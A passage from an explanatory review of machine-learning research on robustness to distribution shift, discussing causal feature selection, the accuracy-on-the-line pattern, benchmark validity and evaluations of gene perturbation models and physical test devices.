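If so, the causal models relied on unstable features and the full models had access to more stable ones, which is the opposite of what the theory describes. Machlanski and colleagues suggest that either the causal labels were wrong or unmeasured variables affected both the features and the label.

They also simulate data in which the relation between the label and the non-causal features reverses in the new environment. The causal predictor then performs better, as it did in the blood-test example after the machine broke. The simulation doesn't show that such reversals occur in any of the 16 tasks.

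In the plots, a large change in a single feature's relation to the label is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the causes as a set were unstable. That relation can change even when the full causal mechanism stays the same. Suppose income depends on education and age by a fixed rule, but older people are better educated in one state and worse educated in another. The relation between education and income will then differ between the states if one ignores age, although a model that uses both causes would work in either.

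Hidden causes are the more likely explanation. *When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where a hidden variable affects both the inputs and the label, and its distribution differs between environments. A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the label can then carry information about the hidden variable. Adding this feature makes the relation between the inputs and the label more stable, even though the inputs vary more. Zuo and Wang's example of a proxy for a missing cause works the same way.

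Reddy and colleagues also report accuracies in new environments on Nastl and Hardt's feature sets:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Every method does worst with the narrow causal set. The other two sets perform similarly, and which one does better depends on the method. Much of the performance loss in the original comparison therefore came from discarding plausible causes, such as obesity in the diabetes task. IRM and V-REx do worse than the standard models on all three sets.

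Nastl and Hardt had already written that their findings don't contradict the theory, and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in data like theirs. So the two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. The worst-case argument for causal predictors assumes that all the causes are observed, the mechanism producing the label stays fixed, and the shifts are strong. Machlanski and colleagues give good reasons to think the first two assumptions failed. But an analyst with a new table of data usually can't verify them, and Machlanski and colleagues don't present a real dataset on which selecting causal features would have helped, so using all the features is the better default for tables like these.

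Nastl and Hardt partly explain why the full models succeed. They note that if the environments are reweightings of one another, the best classifier in one is the best in all of them. This is true if the weights depend only on the features, but it fails if they also depend on the label, as in Colored MNIST, where every environment contains the same combinations of shape, color and label in different proportions.

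They also name two tasks where earlier research suggests that causal methods could help. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital with a model trained on hospital patients, whose survival partly reflects the treatment they received there. The other is predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system, which can affect how staff record a patient's condition but not the condition itself.

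## Do the benchmarks contain the shifts the methods are built for?

Ordinary training is hard to beat on DomainBed and WILDS. One possible reason is that methods for finding stable features don't work well on real data. Another is that the spurious features in these datasets rarely do harm at test time, so removing them gains little. Researchers have looked for evidence of the second explanation by comparing how thousands of networks perform before and after a shift.

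### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to vision transformers. For each pair of datasets, they plotted every model's in-distribution accuracy against its out-of-distribution accuracy. They first applied $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to both accuracies, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

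On many pairs the points fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variance for ImageNet and a newly collected version of its test set, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photos from new cameras, it explained 88% among pretrained networks and 54% among networks trained from scratch. Models lost accuracy after the shift, but the most accurate models before it tended to remain the most accurate. Tuning a model, training it longer or giving it more data from the same source only moved it along the line.

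Many researchers have read this pattern as evidence that spurious features rarely matter in practice. If networks raised their in-distribution accuracy by relying on such features, the most accurate ones should do badly on other distributions. In the Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, the researcher Olawale Salaudeen describes a related trend of trusting ordinary training on very large datasets to work in deployment. He thinks this trust is misplaced in some critical situations.

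### When does a shift expose a spurious feature?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern reflects a flaw in the benchmarks. They claim that most benchmarks don't include changes in spurious features that would harm a network relying on those features. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance, and claim that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives one such condition in words: the spurious feature's relation to the label must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough compared with its noise.

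The example of cows and camels shows where this condition comes from. Let $y$ be $1$ for a cow and $-1$ for a camel, and suppose a network extracts two features, shape $S$ and background $G$:

$$S = y + N_S, \qquad G = my + N_G$$

The noise terms are independent and normal. $N_S$ has variance 1 and $N_G$ has variance $v$. In training, $m = 1$ and $v = 1$. A classifier that predicts by the sign of $S + bG$ has the accuracy

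$$\Phi\left(\frac{1 + bm}{\sqrt{1 + b^2v}}\right)$$

ERM chooses $b = 1$, because shape and background are equally informative in training. Ignoring the background means $b = 0$, which gives $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, in every country. Using the background therefore does harm exactly when

$$1 + bm < \sqrt{1 + b^2v}$$

The table gives the accuracy for different values of $m$, with $v$ fixed at 1.

| Background in the test country | Shape only | Background at half weight | ERM |
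|---|---|---|---|
| As in training, $m = 1$ | 84.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| Half as strong, $m = 0.5$ | 84.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Uninformative, $m = 0$ | 84.1% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Reversed, $m = -1$ | 84.1% | 67.3% | 50.0% |

When the background is half as strong, ERM loses 6.5 points but still scores higher than a method that removed the background perfectly would. The drop therefore doesn't show that ERM needs a more robust training method. The background only starts to hurt the ERM classifier when $m$ falls below 0.41 or, if $m$ stays at 1, when the noise variance exceeds 3. A test set with a milder shift than these would favor ERM over a perfect method for finding stable features.

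Colored MNIST meets the condition in only one of its three environments, the one where color usually disagrees with the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that baseline methods had a large gap between the worst and the median environment after adding an environment where color predicted the label less reliably but still agreed with it more often than not. The gap was much smaller after adding an environment where color usually disagreed with the label.

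### What the correlation can tell us

If networks differ only in $b$, the example supports the argument of Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues. When the background reverses, networks that rely on it more do better in-distribution and worse in the new country, so accuracy on the line no longer holds.

Real networks also differ in how well they recognize the animal. Suppose the shape feature has mean $0.5y$ in a weak network and $2y$ in a strong one, and each network combines shape and background as ERM would. The background then reverses to $m = -0.5$.

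| Network | In-distribution | New country | New country, ignoring the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 86.8% | 41.2% | 69.1% |
| Strong | 98.7% | 94.1% | 97.7% |

The network with the higher in-distribution accuracy also does better in the new country, even though the background harms both. A positive correlation across very different networks therefore does not show that a benchmark lacks harmful shifts. Comparing networks that differ only in their use of the spurious feature would test this more directly.

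Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, which they take as a sign of misspecification. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.80 and 0.99 for seven test sets, all of which fail by this criterion: the sketches in PACS, one photo collection in VLCS, one camera location in Terra Incognita, online comments, chest X-rays, and tumor slides from two hospitals.

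On the tumor slides, how well in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy at a new hospital can depend heavily on which networks are compared. Miller and colleagues listed this dataset as an exception to the linear trend, because networks with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained 944 networks and found correlations of 0.99 at one hospital and 0.80 at the other. A cluster of networks that do badly everywhere could produce a high correlation even if the correlation among the good networks is weak. The rank correlation, less sensitive to outliers, was only 0.48 at the second hospital.

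Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues see some design principles in the few datasets that meet the conditions. One is to look for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change who comes to a hospital and why, while the effects of other diseases on the body stay the same.

This criterion suits a test of whether a method can remove harmful spurious features, but it is little use for estimating how often those features do harm. Benchmarks chosen because higher in-distribution accuracy doesn't help on them would make ERM look worse than it is in ordinary use. If most real shifts only weaken spurious features, ERM may be the right choice for most users, and the benchmarks with accuracy on the line would reflect that correctly.

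### Searching for failures inside a test set

A test set can also contain a harmful shift that doesn't show in the average score. Suppose the background is as informative as in training for 90% of the test pictures and reversed for the other 10%. In the example with $b = 1$, ERM scores 92.1% on the first part and 50% on the second, for an average of 87.9%. The shape classifier scores 84.1% on both, so ERM has the higher average even though it is 34 points worse on the second part.

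Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed a method called OODSelect to find such parts without attribute labels. It works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of networks on the in-distribution data, with different architectures, pretraining and hyperparameters. Measure the in-distribution accuracy of each.
2. Record which out-of-distribution examples each network classifies correctly.
3. Give every example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimize

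$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}, \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

4. Measure the correlation on the selected examples again, using networks that played no part in the search.

Here $\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}$ contains the in-distribution accuracies of all the networks, and $\text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}$ contains their accuracies on the weighted examples, both after the $\Phi^{-1}$ transformation. The second term keeps the number of selected examples close to the chosen size $S$.

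The table shows the largest subset of each test set for which the correlation was $-0.3$ or lower. "Hardest" refers to a subset of the same size, made up of the examples that the most networks misclassified.

| Test set | Correlation, full set | Subset size | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
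| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Tumor slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| Tumor slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

On the chest X-rays, a smaller subset of 30,000 images had a correlation of −0.99. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the excluded ones include centered bobcats in daylight. There is little to find in PACS, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that very small selections like the one from PACS may not be informative.

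### Could the search manufacture the effect?

OODSelect chooses examples that make the correlation negative, so a negative correlation among the networks used in the search is weak evidence that other networks would show one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues therefore used 60% of the networks for the search, 20% to choose settings and 20% for the final results. They also separated networks by architecture family, so that residual networks, for instance, appeared only in the search or only in the final test. Separating the families changed the strength of the correlation but not their conclusions.

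Other checks tested whether the negative correlations depend on which examples are selected. Random subsets of the sizes in the table had correlations between 0.79 and 0.99. Choosing the images least similar to the training data, according to CLIP's representations, also did not reproduce the negative correlations. When the search was rerun with a different subset size, it usually picked overlapping examples, which would be unlikely if the selection were arbitrary.

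The paper reports that using rank correlations does not change its conclusions. That is true for most datasets, but the table shows positive rank correlations for PACS and for the tumor slides from hospital 5. The negative correlations otherwise reported for these two may depend on a few networks with extreme accuracies.

The subset sizes also need careful interpretation, because examples that every network classifies correctly don't affect whether the correlation is positive or negative. Take a test set of 1,000 images:

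- Every network classifies 700 correctly.
- Better networks do better on 200.
- Better networks do worse on 100.

The correlation is positive on the full set. Removing the 200 images on which better networks do better leaves 800 images with a negative correlation, but only 100 of those 800 cause it. A negative correlation on a subset with 77% of the chest X-rays therefore doesn't mean that better networks do worse on 77% of the X-rays.

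Label errors could explain some of those cases. If an image has the wrong label in a two-class dataset, a network that classifies it correctly is counted as wrong, so better networks score lower on mislabeled images. Networks held out from the search will show the same pattern. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation because the hardest examples usually have a correlation near zero. But the correlation was −0.44 among the 7,500 hardest chest X-rays and −0.51 among the 500 hardest slides from hospital 5. Label errors may therefore contribute on these two datasets, which both have only two classes.

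Label errors don't seem to fully explain the negative correlations. If they did, better vision-language models should also have scored lower on the selected examples. But across vision-language models that classify images without further training on the benchmark, the correlations on those examples ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the models are robust, since their training data may have included the benchmark images.

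The search doesn't identify which features are responsible. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found that one category of pleural conditions was more common in the selected chest X-rays than in the full set (68% compared with 61%). Sex, race and the presence of support devices also differed significantly. When they had language models describe what the selected natural images had in common, the descriptions were inconsistent. OODSelect gives good evidence that averages can hide groups of images on which better networks do worse, but weaker evidence that spurious features are the reason. Running the same search on held-out in-distribution data would help show how much of the effect comes from the shift.

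### Do benchmarks with a known spurious feature agree?

Benchmarks with group labels, such as Waterbirds, avoid the problem of identifying the spurious feature. But they rank methods differently, which suggests that they don't all measure the same ability. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for 22 methods. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. Last-layer retraining, for example, ranked first on Waterbirds and second-worst on NICO++.

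Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** networks trained with ERM do much worse on some groups than on others.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark agrees most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

The last criterion requires a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious feature. Bell and colleagues train one network with ERM and another with reweighting by group, then compare the probabilities that they assign to the correct labels in the worst group:

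$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{images, reweighted network})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{images, ERM network})}$$

A high $K$ means that discouraging use of the spurious feature helps a lot. The convergent validity score measures how quickly a benchmark's agreement with others falls as the difference in $K$ between them grows. The second and third columns of the table give standard deviations in percentage points.

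| Benchmark | ERM accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy across methods | $K$ | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 13 | 5 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 24 | 14 | 2.39 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 32 | 23 | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 19 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 36 | 22 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 10 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | 1 | 2 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
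| MultiNLI | 11 | 11 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, fails all three criteria. MultiNLI fails only convergent validity. Its negative $K$ fits Sagawa and colleagues' earlier finding that reweighting did slightly worse than ERM on MultiNLI's worst group.

Waterbirds' top score for convergent validity is probably somewhat inflated, because the comparison includes Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that Bell and colleagues created with urban and rural backgrounds. The two datasets have the same $K$, and close agreement between such near-duplicates raises the scores of both. Statistical validity is also not enough to make a benchmark acceptable. Bell and colleagues say nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels could harm people who don't fit them.

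Four methods had high median worst-group accuracy and varied little between benchmarks: reweighting, resampling, Group DRO and CRT, a form of classifier retraining. Group DRO ranked first when results were averaged over all the benchmarks, but resampling ranked first when only the valid ones were included.

Bell and colleagues suggest measuring $K$ on a new dataset and using the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. When tested on eight datasets, this did at least as well as both ways of averaging on five, including one tie, but was almost 8 points worse than resampling on MetaShift. Its worst-group accuracy averages 71.8% over the eight datasets, compared with 72.3% for always using resampling and 71.5% for always using Group DRO. Resampling is therefore a reasonable default when group labels are available, and matching benchmarks by $K$ doesn't clearly improve on it.

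Dollar Street, one of the eight datasets, contains photographs of household objects from different regions of the world. Its low $K$ suggests that spurious features are not the main reason networks do worse in some regions, so better methods for removing such features may do little to close the gap.

### What a valid test of interventional training would need

A valid test first has to establish that relying on the spurious feature hurts performance on the test data. Colored MNIST meets this condition, since the grayscale network, which can't use color, beats ERM in the test environment. If a network that can't use the spurious feature doesn't beat ERM on another benchmark, a method that removes the feature can't be expected to either. A network trained on the test environment should also do well there, since otherwise the inputs may not contain enough information for any method to succeed.

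A benchmark for methods like RepLIn would need training data that includes real interventions and a record of which variable was set in which examples. DomainBed and WILDS mostly record where each example came from, which is enough for IRM but not for RepLIn. Selecting existing photographs to make two labels independent, as Sreekumar and Boddeti did with CelebA, would not be enough. The benchmark should also vary the number of interventional examples and test on stronger interventions than those in training.

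ERM would need the same interventional examples as the new method, both with resampling and without the observational data. Otherwise, the additional data alone could explain a gain. Every method should receive the same tuning effort and use only validation data available before deployment. The results should include a separate score for each intervention, since an average could hide a large failure on one of them.

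## What happens on data from physical and biological experiments?

Biologists collect data that records which variable they changed in each example. In a Perturb-seq experiment, they use CRISPR to lower or raise the activity of chosen genes in a large pool of cells. They call these interventions perturbations. They then sequence the RNA in each cell to measure the activity of thousands of genes. Cells with no targeted gene serve as controls.

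Each perturbation defines an environment, and researchers can hold out every cell that received it. In *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, for example, the two main screens had 1,543 and 1,092 perturbations, and the test genes were not perturbed in any training cell. The training data still included those genes' natural activity.

These interventions are real but imprecise. CRISPR can lower a gene's activity without setting it to a specific value, so this is closer to a soft intervention than to assigning the activity at random. Some attempts don't affect the targeted gene at all.

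### Predicting one gene from nine others

Shen and colleagues tested DRIG, their linear method that penalizes differences in error between environments, on data from the human cell line RPE1. They kept the ten most active genes and predicted one from the other nine. They trained on 11,485 unperturbed cells and ten interventional environments, each containing 100 to 500 cells with an intervention on one of the ten genes. Several hundred other environments had interventions on genes the model couldn't observe. Of these, Shen and colleagues tested on the 50 where least squares, fitted to the unperturbed cells, did worst.

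DRIG's parameter $\gamma$ sets how large a shift it protects against. As $\gamma$ rose to about 5, DRIG's largest error over the 50 environments fell, and beyond that the error leveled off. The median error fell too. Anchor regression improved in a similar way, but its largest error was higher than DRIG's, which suggests that the interventions changed variances as well as averages. Group DRO did worse than both.

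The usual argument for predicting from direct causes doesn't cover this test, because one training intervention acts on the predicted gene itself and the test interventions act on hidden genes. DRIG's guarantee allows both kinds of intervention. But choosing test environments where one baseline fails makes that baseline look bad. The comparisons with anchor regression and with least squares on all the training data are fairer, and the latter also had larger errors than DRIG at higher $\gamma$. Results on all the test environments would have shown whether DRIG loses accuracy when shifts are mild.

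### Predicting the effect of a new perturbation

Most deep learning on these data has the more ambitious goal of predicting the activity of every gene after a perturbation that nobody has performed. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared seven deep models with much simpler ones. Five of the seven, including scGPT and scFoundation, were foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on RNA data from many cells. The other two were GEARS, which uses a database of gene functions, and CPA.

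The first test used cells in which researchers had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The additive baseline uses no pairs at all. It adds up the two separate effects on a logarithmic scale:

$$\hat y = y^A + y^B - y^{\varnothing}$$

Here $y^A$ and $y^B$ are the average profiles after each single perturbation, and $y^{\varnothing}$ is the control profile. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this baseline, where error is the distance between the predicted and observed activity of the 1,000 most active genes.

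The additive baseline can't predict interactions, where the combined effect of two perturbations differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of gene pair and measured gene. No deep model detected interactions better than a baseline that always predicts the control profile. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two other foundation models didn't vary between perturbations.

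The second test used single perturbations absent from training, in three datasets. The linear baseline has the form

$$Y \approx G W P^\top + b$$

where each row of $G$ describes a measured gene, each row of $P$ describes a perturbation, and $b$ is the average profile over the training perturbations. None of the deep models consistently beat this baseline, or even $b$ alone. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report a simple baseline that outperforms deep models.

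The linear model consistently beat all the other approaches when Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues fitted its $P$ to a separate perturbation screen. For two of the three datasets, that screen used a different cell line. Pretraining on unperturbed cells helped only a little, even though datasets of unperturbed cells are far larger. This favors interventional data, but the comparison isn't quite equal. A perturbation has a row in this $P$ only if the separate screen included it, so the winning model had information about each test perturbation that the others lacked.

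*Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) treats cell lines as environments more directly. Models trained on three cell lines and predicted responses in a fourth. Averaging the training lines' responses to the same perturbation gave the highest correlation with the observed changes. The best deep model, which the paper introduces, reached a correlation of 0.460, compared with 0.515 for a linear model that uses text descriptions of genes.

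### Are the metrics to blame?

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* attributes such results largely to the choice of metric. It argues that a good metric should score a positive control, built from real measurements of the same perturbation, clearly better than an uninformative prediction. Squared error often fails this test on the paper's 14 datasets. On metrics that pass, deep models beat the mean and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive one.

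A calculation in Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *AmbiModBench*, shows how squared error can favor the mean. Suppose the response to a perturbation is $m + s$, where $m$ is common to all perturbations and $s$ is specific to this one. Let $q$ be an unbiased but noisy estimate of the response, with total error variance $V$. If the prediction is $m + a(q - m)$, its expected squared error, apart from noise in the test measurement, is

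$$(1-a)^2\|s\|^2 + a^2 V$$

With $\|s\|^2 = 1$ and $V = 3$, predicting the mean ($a = 0$) gives an error of 1, and using the full estimate ($a = 1$) gives 3, even if the estimate comes from a second run of the same experiment. The error is lowest, at 0.75, when $a = 0.25$, so training on squared error pushes predictions for different perturbations toward each other. *Diversity by Design* (2025) describes this as mode collapse and proposes a weighted error for both scoring and training models.

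Correlation between predicted and observed changes can also mislead. Perturbed cells often differ from control cells in the same way whatever the target, so a model that ignores the target can still score highly. *Systema* therefore proposes measuring changes from the average perturbed cell instead of from control cells. In a November 2025 talk, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) accept that this is more robust but object that it is harder to interpret and lacks an obvious baseline. They also point out that scoring only the most strongly affected genes leaves out all negative examples, so a model could predict large changes in unaffected genes without being penalized.

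The critics have shown that a model with a higher squared error than the mean may still have learned something about individual perturbations. But someone who needs accurate values for the whole profile should still prefer the mean to such a model, and beating an uninformative baseline on another metric is a weak test.

Huang and colleagues measured how much simple models learn about individual perturbations. For each model, they calculated the share of the 100 most affected genes whose direction of change it predicted correctly, then subtracted the share that the training mean predicted correctly. On RPE1 cells, kernel ridge regression scored 2.31 percentage points above the training mean, with a 95% interval of 1.45 to 3.18. It did no better than the training mean on a second dataset, and the result on a third was too uncertain to interpret. They also found that shuffling the predicted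 changes among the genes does not change the score on two popular distance metrics.

Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*, found a problem with metrics that compare lists of significantly changed genes. Many models predict one profile per perturbation, and the scoring software copies it once for each measured cell. The significance test then treats the copies as independent cells. Suppose a predicted value is higher than the values in 60 of 100 control cells. As a single observation, its test statistic is 0.34, well below the usual threshold of 1.96 before correction for multiple tests. A hundred copies raise the statistic to 2.6, which passes that threshold. In their data, 67.1% of combinations of perturbation and gene counted as significant. On one metric, the best-scoring method changed in 86.7% of evaluations when they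 scored thousands of genes instead of 50.

After limiting this effect, Panagopoulos and colleagues compared eight methods on six datasets. The best was a random forest using a database of gene functions, followed by one using features from scFoundation. Both did better overall than the linear methods, as well as GEARS and a newer deep model. All methods ran with default settings, so tuning might change the order. The 2025 result therefore needs qualifying, since linear models aren't the best available and pretrained features can help. But there is still little evidence that deep predictors use these features better than simple predictors do.

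### Devices with a known causal graph

Nobody knows the full causal graph of a cell, but Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two devices whose physics is simple enough for their causal graphs to be known. They checked these graphs with randomized experiments. The wind tunnel has fans, a hatch and barometers. The light tunnel has a colored light source, two rotating polarizers, light sensors and a camera. A computer can set 32 of the light tunnel's 41 numerical and categorical variables, and the device can take tens of thousands of pictures a day.

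In one test, the researchers used linear regression to predict a light sensor's reading. The model that used only the direct causes, the brightness of the red, green and blue lights, had the most stable error across interventions. Models with more variables were more accurate on the training distribution but less accurate when an intervention affected the extra variables. The blood-test example showed the same pattern. In Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, by contrast, using all the features worked best. The theory's assumptions hold much better in the tunnel than in census or hospital records, because the researchers know the main causes, the sensor's mechanism stays the same, and the interventions are deliberate.

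Neural networks did worse under shifts too. A small convolutional network predicted the color settings from camera images, and its error grew when the mix of colors, the polarizer angles or the camera settings changed. In the wind tunnel, a network that predicted the hatch position from a pressure curve failed when the barometer averaged a different number of samples, even though this barely alters the curve. These networks had only ordinary training, so the experiments show the problem but don't test IRM, Group DRO or RepLIn as a solution.

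### Can an algorithm recover the settings from images?

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used the light tunnel to test methods that try to recover hidden variables. The hidden variables were the three brightness settings and the two polarizer angles. Gamella and colleagues chose one method from each of three families:

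- **Contrastive learning**, by Buchholz and colleagues, compares unaltered data with data from interventions on one variable at a time. It received 60,000 images from six environments.
- **Multiview learning** looks for the variables that several kinds of measurement share, such as an image and a sensor reading.
- **CITRIS** uses sequences over time and knows which variable, if any, someone intervened on at each step.

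They also ran each method on data from a simulator that imitates the tunnel without noise.

| Method and score | Ideal | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, correlation with the true variables | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive, errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, fit to the matching variable | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, largest fit to a wrong variable | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

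The contrastive method worked fairly well in simulation but failed on the real images. Its theory and code assume that the same settings always produce the same image. In the tunnel, the light source flickers and the sensors add noise, and the strength of this noise depends on the polarizer angles. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise. This is the most likely explanation, though the simulated images may differ from real ones in other ways. Adding realistic noise to the simulator would test this explanation.

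The failed assumption can't explain the other results, because CITRIS and the multiview method did about as badly on simulated data as on real data. The multiview method recovered the colors from images and light sensors, but not the polarizer angles from images and angle sensors, even though those sensors measure the angles almost exactly. The images contain the angles, since a network of the same design learned to predict them from labeled examples. Gamella and colleagues tried a wide range of hyperparameters and consulted the inventors of two of the methods, but they can't rule out that a different architecture or more data would help.

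The experiment tests only the step from settings to measurements. A computer generated the causal relations among the settings to match each method's assumptions, so we can't learn from the results whether such relations occur in nature.

### What carries over to image and text classifiers?

The gene comparisons are a poor guide to whether interventional training makes classifiers robust. They test whether a model can predict the effect of an intervention it has never seen, whereas a robust classifier has to keep predicting the same label when something other than the label changes. DRIG's experiment is closer to the classifier's problem, but it uses a linear model, and its inputs are nine named variables instead of pixels. None of these experiments involves text.

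The light tunnel does produce images, but its results are more relevant to methods that learn without labels than to RepLIn, which trains on labels for the variables it separates. Ordinary supervised networks could predict all five settings from the tunnel's images. The failure of CITRIS still shows that knowing the intervention targets doesn't guarantee a useful representation. Pictures of a light source through two polarizers are also much simpler than photographs of animals, and Gamella and colleagues caution that success in the chambers may not transfer to more complex systems.

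The tunnel could still provide the test that RepLIn lacks. Its computer could make a polarizer angle follow the color of the light in most pictures, set the angle at random in the rest, and record which pictures had random angles. Unlike selecting existing portraits from CelebA, this would physically change what the camera captures.
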